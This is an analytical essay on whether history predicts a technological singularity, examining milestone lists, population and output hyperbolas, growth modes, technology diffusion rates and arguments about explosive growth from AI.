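|---|---|---|
| The compiler's own geometric pattern | about 2022 | 2004 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2029 | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues' model | 2058 ± 17.8 | 2016 ± 2.9 |

Bellina and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Korotayev's to fitting techniques. For Modis's list, a simpler cause is that Modis counts his dates back from 2000, while they counted the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the internet milestone in 2015. Correcting this moves their singularity date to 2038, with Korotayev's 2029 within their margin of error. It also moves their forecasts for the next two milestones from 2045 and 2065 to 2025 and 2045.

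They stress that real events come one at a time and that a model with separate steps never becomes infinite. That is true if each step is a fixed number of years, but their forecast uses steps of one milestone each, and every step multiplies the rate by 1.513. The gaps of 45, 30 and 20 years form a geometric series that converges around 2103 on their dating, so their forecast delays the singularity by about 45 years but doesn't remove it.

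To illustrate the general danger of such dates, they borrow an example from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors, who in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to world population. Charlemagne, using population data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have predicted one about 30 years ahead. If the data had followed a single hyperbola, both men would have predicted the same year.

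In 1909 the historian Henry Adams published an essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, that Korotayev thinks was the earliest attempt to calculate a singularity from human history. Adams supposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years would follow, then a final one of about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come around 2025.

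Both years have passed without thought reaching its limit. Korotayev notes that 2025 is close to the dates from later fits, but Adams reached it only by moving the end of a phase to a round number. His rule also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years. If Adams had worked in months, he would have put the end of thought in 1905, four years before his essay.

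### Who chooses the events

Korotayev had serious doubts about these lists himself. He distrusted the choice of events, their descriptions and many of the dates. He changed his mind when Panov's list gave nearly the same equation as Modis's:

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01

Panov, in Moscow, and Modis, in Geneva, worked separately and had no source in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian research, while Modis used works published in English. Their lists agree on both the name and the date of only one event, the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, with little overlap. Such different lists still give the same curve, which Korotayev takes as evidence that the curve describes something real.

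The curve may hardly depend on what the events are. Modis's papers date agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000 years ago. Korotayev considers this a misprint and swaps the two events, but the fit stays exactly the same because the equation uses only the dates.

Any list whose dates are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale will produce something close to a hyperbola. If someone picks 27 dates at random in this way, between ten billion years ago and five years ago, the gap after each event will tend to be proportional to the event's age, and a hyperbola will typically account for about 97 percent of the variation. Because the dates span about nine powers of ten, a gap that is off by a factor of two barely affects that percentage.

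The real lists reach 99.9 percent, better than random ones, because their events are more evenly spaced. On Modis's list, the gap from one milestone to the next is always between a third and three-quarters of the time from the earlier one to 2029. This is partly because his time buckets widen with age, so events close together on a logarithmic scale merge into one milestone and very small gaps disappear. Panov had no such procedure, but an author who wants each revolution to seem as important as the last may space them similarly by judgement.

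The list depends on the rule for choosing events. Aunger counted only new sources of energy, so his list ends with nuclear power and omits the internet. A fair test would need a rule that people can apply without knowing an event's date. Modis's requirement that events be equally important is not such a rule, because his formula bases an event's importance partly on the time until the next event.

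### Memory and the recent past

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers both a list of turning points and a reason to distrust it. In *2006*, a history of AI with forecasts for the next 25 years, Schmidhuber (2007) counts back in 80-year lifetimes from a point he calls Omega, around 2040. He finds a major development 512 lifetimes before Omega, when modern humans spread out from Africa, and others at 256, 128, 64 and so on, halving each time down to half a lifetime, when personal computers and the Web arrived. He allows for an error of not much more than 10 percent in each date.

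Allowing a margin of 10 percent either side of each date is generous, because on a logarithmic scale these margins cover 29 percent of the time between the dates. If a historian can think of ten candidate turning points in each interval, the chance that at least one falls within a margin is about 97 percent.

Schmidhuber tells readers to treat the list with skepticism. He was born in 1963 and would like to live to see Omega, which may have led him to notice the patterns that suit him. He also suggests that people's memories and history books may give equal space to intervals that double in length going back in time. The half-century from 100 to 50 years ago, the century before it, and the two centuries before that would then each get the same amount of space.

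This explanation predicts the shape that Korotayev found. If a compiler picks one event for each halving of the distance to the present, the event after one x years ago comes x/2 years later, so the rate at that point is 2/x per year. Korotayev's fit to Modis's list is 2.054/x, where x is the time left until 2029. He is most impressed that the power of x is so close to 1 in both lists, but remembering the same number of events from each halving makes it exactly 1.

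Under the memory explanation, the curve should reach infinity when the list was written, not in 2029. But compilers are slow to include very recent events, which could push the fitted date some decades later. A better test would compare lists from different centuries. The fitted date should fall shortly after each list was written if memory produces the pattern, but should be the same for every list if the hyperbola is real. Adams's first calculation put the climax 12 years after he wrote, which seems to fit the memory explanation, but it is only one case and he used a different method.

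Modis raises the same possibility in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether people in a thousand years will know what Facebook or the internet was. He concedes that memory alone could explain the whole pattern, in which case there may have been no large-scale acceleration.

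The acceleration in these lists is real, although memory can distort its shape and therefore any date that depends on that shape. Early humans made much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and no industrial revolution is missing from the record of that time.

The independence of Modis's and Panov's sources is a weak defence against this objection. Both men wrote within a few years of 2000 and used mostly late twentieth-century sources, so the same bias could affect both lists. Korotayev makes a better argument, that world population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. More people might mean more inventors,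 and so a shorter wait for the next breakthrough.

This supports the human part of Panov's list, although the population factor depends on where he put his revolutions. It can't explain why the same curve fits the billions of years before there were people. Bellina and colleagues add that the population curve describes the total number of people, while the milestone curve describes only the rate of milestones, whose total grows much more slowly.

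### Why the date on a log-log chart is always now

A separate objection concerns how Kurzweil drew his chart. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum asked why the singularity was still 40 years away when the line on the log-log version seemed to show that it was imminent. Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot can't validly be extended, and that a valid graph of exponential growth has a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis.

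Kurzweil can reject the log-log plot, but the kind of graph he recommends instead counts against his claim that the pattern is exponential. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a graph, and Korotayev shows that the milestones bend sharply upwards.

The writer Kevin Kelly turned Drum's question into a general argument on his website, The Technium. He wrote that any log-log graph of this kind shows a singularity at time zero, which is always the present. The horizontal axis runs in equal steps from 10,000 years ago to 1,000, then 100, then 10, and never reaches today. As the line descends towards the present, the gaps between events shrink towards zero. Someone who made the chart in 1800 and counted back from that year would have drawn a similar line leading to 1800.

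Kelly overstates his case when he says that this happens to any graph. American presidential elections, which come every four years, would form a horizontal line on the same axes, with no singularity. Logarithmic axes don't create acceleration, but they make it hard to see when the gaps would reach zero, since the chart looks almost the same whether that date is 2000, 2029 or 2045. Korotayev partly avoids Kelly's objection because he estimated the zero point from the data, but only the last few gaps affected the result.

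Kurzweil (2006) answers more fully in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, saying that Kelly attacks a claim he never made. His metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, where density is high but not infinite and outsiders find it hard to see further in. This removes the objection that nothing real becomes infinite, but it also gives up the definite date at which a curve would become infinite. The chart then no longer works as a countdown, because nothing on it marks the point where change becomes too fast to see past.

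One of Kelly's readers later offered a different defence of the singularity, arguing that society might reorganise suddenly with no change in the pace of invention, just as water cooling at a steady rate turns to ice at a particular temperature. Kelly agreed that such a transition could come "any day now", and said he had wrongly merged it with the idea of an intelligence explosion. If he is right, the transition could not be predicted from the gaps between past events, whichever curve fits them best.

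## World population and output over the long run

World population has grown from a few million at the end of the last ice age to more than eight billion. Unlike a list of turning points, this record doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois used it to predict the date on which the population would become infinite.

### A date for infinity

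Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles, whose numbers follow a logistic curve, but argued that people are different because they communicate. People form coalitions, and a large enough coalition can act as a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. In their equation, the growth rate rises with the population N:

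(dN/dt)/N = a0·N^(1/k), which gives N = K/(t0 − t)^k

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) fits the curve N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where N is world population and t is the year, to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit has k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t0 = 2026.87, with a typical error of about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost a true hyperbola.

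The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the choice of day was a joke. *Ingenious* (2020), a profile of von Foerster, calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates and, for 2026, its projection.

| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) |
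|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For three decades, population ran slightly ahead of the formula. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts it ahead even in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday, though newer estimates show the two about level by then. After that, the formula's results became far too high. For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, it gives 1.7 trillion people, about two hundred times the real number. Even if doomsday is postponed by the full margin of error, to 2032, the formula still gives more than 30 billion people today.

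The population growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than total population did. The curve implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until population becomes infinite, so the rate should have risen from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8 percent by 1990, when total population still seemed to fit the curve.

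Von Foerster and his co-authors expected people to be "squeezed to death" unless societies cut the average family to just over two children. They didn't expect starvation, because technology had kept up with population for two thousand years. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. The United Nations' 2024 projections have population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a related model to population figures through 2019. The median date for population becoming infinite moved to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

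### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built on earlier work by Ronald Lee to propose a mechanism for the hyperbola. In its simplest form, the mechanism has three steps.

1. Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and any number of people can use an idea at once. Technology, A, therefore improves at a rate proportional to population, P: (dA/dt)/A = g·P.
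2. Better technology raises output, but land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last: Y = A·P^α, with α below 1.
3. When income per head rises above subsistence, y, families raise more children until income falls back. Population therefore settles where Y/P = y, which gives P = (A/y)^(1/(1 − α)).

The third equation makes population grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Putting in the first gives

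(dP/dt)/P = g·P/(1 − α)

This is a hyperbola. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people, who have about 3 percent more ideas a year. Kremer tested whether growth rates rise with population raised to some power B. The equation above implies B = 1. Roodman reports two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22, the second from data up to 1960.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest, and by 1500 the ranking by technology and population density matched the ranking by size. But there are only four regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and domesticable animals.

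The third step, in which population follows output, stopped holding in the countries that industrialised first. From about 1880, families there grew richer and had fewer children. The economist Oded Galor argues that new technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Once population no longer follows output, only the first equation still applies. If population is constant at P*, technology grows exponentially at the rate g·P*, or more slowly if new ideas become harder to find.

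World population kept accelerating for decades after that because death rates in poorer countries fell before birth rates did. Von Foerster's formula therefore fitted well even in years when the most likely cause of the growth it described had disappeared from the richest economies. Bellina and colleagues derive the same hyperbola from the number of possible pairs in a population, which rises roughly with the square of its size, without using ideas or incomes. Unlike Kremer's model, theirs includes nothing that could explain the slowdown.

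In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the broken feedback loop to reconcile two facts. Growth in world output sped up over ten thousand years, when people, capital and technology could all accumulate together, yet income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years.

### Growth in steps

World output may have sped up in a few jumps, with steady growth between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the last two million years into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate. The May 2000 revision fits models to 54 estimates of world output, and Hanson's preferred model has three modes.

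| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part of the economy | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

Hanson joined an old mode with output x to a new one with output y using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The switch is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also made farming more productive.

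Each mode grew well over a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson also counted an earlier step, from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the spread of human hunters. If the next speedup matches one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, it would grow about 70 million-fold in a year. If still faster modes followed the same pattern, even an infinite series of them would fit into a few months, because each would last a fixed fraction as long as the one before. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable but thinks one more mode is possible within a century.

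He suggests that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, and then grows unnoticed inside the old one. Scientific journals may be an example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took a century to double.

The forecast depends heavily on how the growth modes are combined. When Hanson added four exponentials, the result fit the data almost as well as his preferred model, but it had a mode that doubled every 58 years between farming and an industrial mode that doubled every 15 years. On that version, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The date of the next transition is no more certain. Under the preferred model, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting.

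Growth since 2000 is also evidence against the preferred model. In 2020, when the model's old and new parts are equal, the economy should grow at the average of their two rates, doubling about every 12.5 years. But world output took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, so growth hadn't sped up from the 15-year doubling time Hanson gave for his own day.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

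Roodman kept the smooth curve but let chance disturb it. Informally, his model for world output Y is

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

The first term makes growth rise with the size of the economy, and δ allows for gradual decay or gain. A plague or a bad climate could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and the delay would persist because a smaller economy grows more slowly. B was about 1 for population in Kremer's feedback loop, and Roodman's preferred estimate for output since 10,000 BC is 0.55 (standard error 0.05).

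Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data give dates from 2041 to 2060. If the model's equation is right, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. When Roodman extended the data back to a million years ago, one of 99 simulated histories starting then took off, so under the model civilisation looks like a fluke.

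Roodman's model fits the recent data badly. Roodman calculated where each observation fell in the range the model predicted from the previous one. The results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 rose steadily, but since 1960 each result has been lower than the last. Without shocks or decay, the growth rate on the model's curve is 1/B divided by the years left before infinity, or about 6.5 percent in 2019. Actual growth averaged 3.7 percent over the previous 19 years. When Roodman ran the model on data ending in 2000, it projected infinity in 2031, which was 31 years away. In 2019 the projected date was still 28 years away, only three years closer than it had been in 2000.

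Roodman treats the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests, not as a forecast. In one simulation, he added natural resources that renew slowly and shrink as output rises. The economy accelerated as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. The historical series doesn't indicate which outcome to expect.

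He also questions the expectation of steady growth. If output feeds back into every input, including population and technology, almost any starting point leads to acceleration or decline, and growth is constant only when the modeller assumes it. This is a good reason not to take constant growth for granted, but it doesn't show that output still feeds back into population, and falling birth rates suggest that it does not.

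### How much of the past is guesswork

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early figures can support any curve. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted population up to 1700, the 95 percent range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes B = 0, plain exponential growth. He finds it at least as likely that growth rates rose once, around the Industrial Revolution, as that the rise continued an older trend.

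His objection also applies to Hanson. Hanson's preferred fit has an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But one widely used dataset gives a margin of error of 75 percent for world population in the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. A curve that fits such estimates to within 2 percent is partly fitting the compilers' guesses.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the comments on the essay. On standard estimates, population grew about fivefold from the year 1 to 1700. Growth at that pace over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied population 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up before the Industrial Revolution. But Christiano conceded that the argument depends on the estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled from the year 1 to 1500, the same calculation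 gives about 100-fold growth, which is much easier to accept.

He also objected that three separate exponentials need more parameters than one curve, and that growth since 1500, the best-documented part of the record, sped up over centuries. Garfinkel replied that a change from farming to industry could take centuries and follow no simple curve. A single event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, also raised population in that period.

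Roodman made the narrower point in his own comment that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any positive B gives a singularity. He is correct, but Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 does not settle whether B is positive. Roodman had also tested how data errors would affect his result by lowering all the early figures by their full margin of error and then raising them all. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043. This is reassuring if the figures are all too high or all too low, but errors that vary between centuries could change the pattern of growth much more.

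*A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, concludes that the data fit acceleration reasonably well but are ambiguous. Bellina and colleagues later fitted world output from 700 to 2018 and found that it rose roughly as 1/(T − t)², which corresponds to a B of 0.5. This agrees well with Roodman's estimate, but the fit covers much of the same history and does not compare the hyperbola with a one-off change.

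Data since 1960 distinguish the two views better than the ancient figures do. Growth in recent decades has been slower than a hyperbola requires, but it is consistent with growth rates that rose once and then stayed at their new level. If growth has risen in one or more jumps, however, the past offers very little evidence about when the next might come. Christiano concluded only "maybe, maybe not", which he thought was enough to unsettle anyone who assumes that the future will resemble the last few decades.

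### Steady growth at the frontier

Some of the growth in world output comes from poor countries catching up with rich ones, which can raise growth only for a time. To see how fast an economy can grow without copying others, economists look at the technological frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. In the United States, output per head has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. At that rate it doubles every 41 years. For the frontier as a whole, Davidson reports growth of about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration and some sign of a recent slowdown.

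A frontier series is much more reliable than one that goes back to the Stone Age, but it is uncertain why it grows so steadily. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth supplies a steadily growing number of researchers. Roodman objects that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while income per head grew as before. A rising share of people in research could have made up for this fall, and the 18-fold increase in the research behind Moore's law is some evidence that it did. But that share can't rise forever, so if its rise has kept growth steady, growth will eventually slow unless something other than people can do the research.

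Some economists doubt that frontier growth is exponential. They study total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the usual model, it rises by a fixed percentage a year. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that it rises by a fixed amount instead, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts follow it too.

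If productivity stands at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1 percent now but by only half a percent once it reaches 200. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look like one exponential over two centuries. The steady long-run average may therefore be partly due to rare increases in the yearly gain, and without another such increase, percentage growth in productivity will decline.

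The table shows what would happen between 2019 and 2040 if each pattern continued. Total output, output per head and productivity are different quantities, so the rows show the pace of each and are not alternative forecasts of a single number.

| Pattern that continues | Level in 2040, compared with 2019 | Infinite at a definite date? |
|---|---|---|
| World output on Roodman's curve, without shocks | 12 times | Yes, 2047 |
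| World output in Hanson's preferred model, with no new mode | 3.4 times | No |
| World output, doubling every 19 years | 2.2 times | No |
| US output per head, at 1.7 percent a year | 1.4 times | No |
| Productivity, gaining 1 percent of its 2019 level each year | 1.2 times | No |

The first row can be compared with events before 2040. In 1990, von Foerster's formula still gave nearly the right population, but actual growth was already far slower than the formula implied. On Roodman's curve, the world economy should be growing by almost 9 percent a year in 2026, but in recent years it has grown by about 3 percent a year.

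## Whether steady transitions in the past count against a singularity

The argument from steady transitions to the absence of a singularity has three premises:

1. For about a century, new technologies have taken roughly the same time to spread.
2. A singularity requires those times to shrink without limit.
3. Whatever set them in the past will go on setting them.

If all of this is true, no singularity is near. Aunger reasoned this way from his energy transitions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The paper's main reason for doubting a sudden takeoff is "the lack of historical precedent". New general-purpose technologies have always performed poorly and been expensive at first. People then needed time to improve them, build supply chains, reorganise businesses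 and persuade investors.

The opposite argument has the same form:

1. For centuries, turning points have come closer together, and population and output have grown ever faster.
2. If this continues, change will become infinite, or too fast for people to follow, within decades.
3. Whatever caused the acceleration will go on causing it.

Both arguments assume that the causes of a past pattern will persist, and each kind of reasoning has failed before. In 1750, someone could have cited many centuries of slow growth as proof that no industrial revolution was coming. In 1960, von Foerster and his co-authors extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population, but the growth rate began to fall within about a decade.

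### What thirty products can rule out

Studies of household products disagree about whether they spread faster than they used to. When a study finds no trend, it matters how large a trend it could have missed. The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose a researcher has 30 products that came out at even intervals over 75 years. Their durations scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm, so a typical product takes about 1.65 times as long as the trend predicts, or 1.65 times less. If σ is this scatter, t a product's launch year and t̄ the average launch year, the standard error of the trend is

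σ/√(Σ(t − t̄)²) = 0.5/122.6, or about 0.4 percent a year

The 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 0.8 percent a year. Even if the best estimate is exactly zero, durations could be halving about every 85 years without the researcher detecting it.

Greene and colleagues found a speed-up of about this size, 0.7 percent a year, and could detect it because they had 1,750 series covering more than two and a half centuries. With only 75 years of launches, a researcher would need about 480 products to bring the margin down to 0.2 percent a year. A sample that mixed cars with canals and steel furnaces would need even more, because its durations would vary more widely.

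The same 30 products can still rule out some kinds of singularity. Suppose the products came out between 1925 and 2000, and that durations shrink in proportion to the time left until they reach zero.

| Year durations reach zero | Duration in 2000, as a share of 1925 | Average fall per year | Above the 0.8 percent margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 38 percent | 1.3 percent | Yes |
| 2075 | 50 percent | 0.9 percent | Barely |
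| 2100 | 57 percent | 0.7 percent | No |
| 2200 | 73 percent | 0.4 percent | No |

A flat trend would be good evidence that transition durations were not already on course to vanish by 2045, but weak evidence about 2100 and no evidence about a process that began after 2000. But a small hidden trend would add little support for a singularity. If durations halve every 85 years, a transition that takes 40 years today will still take 20 years in 2111.

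Some versions of the argument rely on examples rather than statistical analysis. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating* points out that television reached half of American homes within eight years, while home robots, fitness trackers and 3D printers remained far below that level years after launch. But this compares an old success with recent disappointments and leaves out the products that failed in television's day. ITIF also cites growth of "just 3.8 percent per year" in American patents as a sign that change isn't speeding up, though at that rate the number of new patents doubles in less than 19 years.

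### Faster change with the same durations

Suppose every technology takes 30 years to spread. If a new one comes out every ten years, three are spreading at any time, and if one comes out every year, 30 are. The number that finish spreading each year equals the number that came out 30 years earlier, so a fixed duration delays the effects of faster invention without reducing them. If the number of new technologies per year were heading for infinity in 2045, the number of completed transitions per year would be heading for infinity in 2075. Each transition can also bring a larger change than the one before, as the American road network did after the railways.

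If people could absorb only a limited number of changes at once, the pace of change would have to level off. If they could absorb ten at a time and each took 30 years, they could complete at most one every three years, however many inventions were available. Aunger's suggestion that societies can absorb change only so fast makes most sense as a limit on simultaneous changes. To support it, researchers would have to count how many transitions happened at the same time in each period, which studies that time one technology after another don't do. Grübler suspected that the number of simultaneous transitions had grown.

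A finite-time singularity requires some interval to shrink towards zero, but that interval need not be the time people take to adopt new technology. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and calls the time each round takes the generation time. If the generation time stays fixed, capability cannot become infinite by any date, no matter how much each round adds. If it falls to zero fast enough, even rounds that each add the same amount can produce a singularity. A laboratory could shorten its generation time while households and factories adopted its products no faster than before.

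Vinge's singularity requires one transition, to intelligence greater than human, which could take an ordinary 30 years. It does not require any interval to shrink to zero.

Moll and Imas (2026), two economists who are optimistic about AI, expect its capabilities to advance faster than people put them to use. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they say they think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. Yet they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. If they are right, Vinge's singularity could arrive well before the break in human affairs that Ulam described. But a lag could delay that break without preventing it, and they make no claim about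 2080 or 2100.

### What sets the durations

The time a technology takes to spread depends partly on how long the old equipment lasts, as it did when cars replaced horses. AI could give the owner of a steel furnace a reason to scrap it before it wears out. Suppose an old machine costs $100 a year to run, and a new one costs $60 a year to run plus $70 a year to pay for. The owner keeps the old machine. If AI makes new machines cheaper to design and build, so that the payments fall to $30 a year, the owner saves money by replacing the old machine at once.

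ITIF argues that the telephone spread slowly because most Americans were poor when it went on sale, and Van den Bulte's results also suggest that purchasing power affects how fast products spread. This explanation weakens the case for constant durations, because it implies that people adopt products sooner as they grow richer. AI could continue that trend by raising incomes, but it could also raise output while many people lose their pay. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the AI company Anthropic has described an extreme scenario in which the economy grows by 15.4 percent a year while unemployment is 12 percent.

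The same article objects that economists study how much more AI could help people produce but seldom ask what the extra production would be for. Growth depends on products that people want, and they may want some services only from other people. In the most pessimistic case in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), customers insist on humans for a quarter of all tasks, and other goods are poor substitutes for what those humans provide. Even then, output could rise eightfold if AI supplied everything else without limit. With values the paper treats as more realistic, output could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

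These factors show how far output could rise but not how fast. An eightfold rise over ten years is growth of 23 percent a year, but over 75 years it is only 2.8 percent, so human preferences could allow an enormous change that happens slowly.

Of the delays in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, capable AI could most directly shorten the time it takes to invent and improve a technology. Delays from habits and organisation may be the hardest to predict. Existing firms would still have to retrain staff and rearrange their work, as factory owners did for electricity, but a new firm that used AI in place of most employees would have few people to retrain and might avoid much of this delay. It would still need buildings, power, permits and customers. The assumption that the old causes of delay will persist is therefore safest for construction and regulation, and least safe for research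 and work done entirely on computers.

### Which past technologies resemble AI

A forecast from history also depends on which past cases the forecaster compares with AI. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes changed how people live while growth per person in rich countries stayed around 2 percent. They conclude that a new technology chosen at random has only a small chance of causing explosive growth, and they would not expect even fusion power to cause it.

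They argue that AI able to do nearly all human work would be different. A company can reinvest its profits in more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. AI that replaced workers would remove this limit, and most standard growth models then allow explosive growth. Given near-complete automation, they think such growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century, and they call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. They admit that the prediction extends these models beyond the conditions in which they have been seen to work.

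Their argument gives a good reason not to treat AI as another technology like electricity, but only if AI can do nearly all human work. An AI that handles many office tasks but still needs people for the rest is much more like the computer, so the computer's record is relevant to it. Historical data can't determine which of these AI will become.

People in the AI industry may make the opposite mistake. Moll suggests in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) that they expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. He thinks industry insiders did the same in Germany's gas crisis of 2022. The diffusion data support his caution, since infrastructure has spread far more slowly than digital technologies. But the speed at which refrigerators and radios spread is an equally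 poor guide to how fast a laboratory can improve software.

### History, philosophy and starting beliefs

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this dispute is more about history and philosophy than the technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Vinge treat the outcome as inevitable, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom treat it as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics such as Modis also forecast the distant future, but they use different curves. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

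Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, progresses steadily if the two keep pace, and reaches a singularity if innovations grow faster. They believe that no answer to these questions is scientifically proven, and that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof because they need favourable answers to all three.

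The burden of proof seems more even than that. Anyone who argues from steady durations also assumes that history will continue as before, and has to explain why innovations and bottlenecks should stay in balance. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, by contrast, does not depend on any historical trend continuing. Evidence can also settle more than Fisher and Severini allow, since events have already refuted the population hyperbola and Modis's exponential. But they are right that no measurement of past durations can establish that old causes will persist.

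*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) attributes the disagreement to what people believed before they heard any arguments about AI. Its author is a sceptic who had taken part in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu. The essay's main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 5 percent and the experts' was 25 percent. After the groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting each other's answers, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

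The author concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Economic models, for example, produce runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so they give people little reason to change their minds. People are left with their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

Such a gap can persist even if both groups reason correctly from the same evidence. Suppose they see new evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Each group should double its odds, which moves the superforecasters from 2.5 to about 5 percent and the experts from 25 to 40 percent. They are now further apart in percentage points than before. Evidence a hundred times as likely if explosive growth is coming would bring them to 72 and 97 percent, but nobody in the dispute has evidence that strong.

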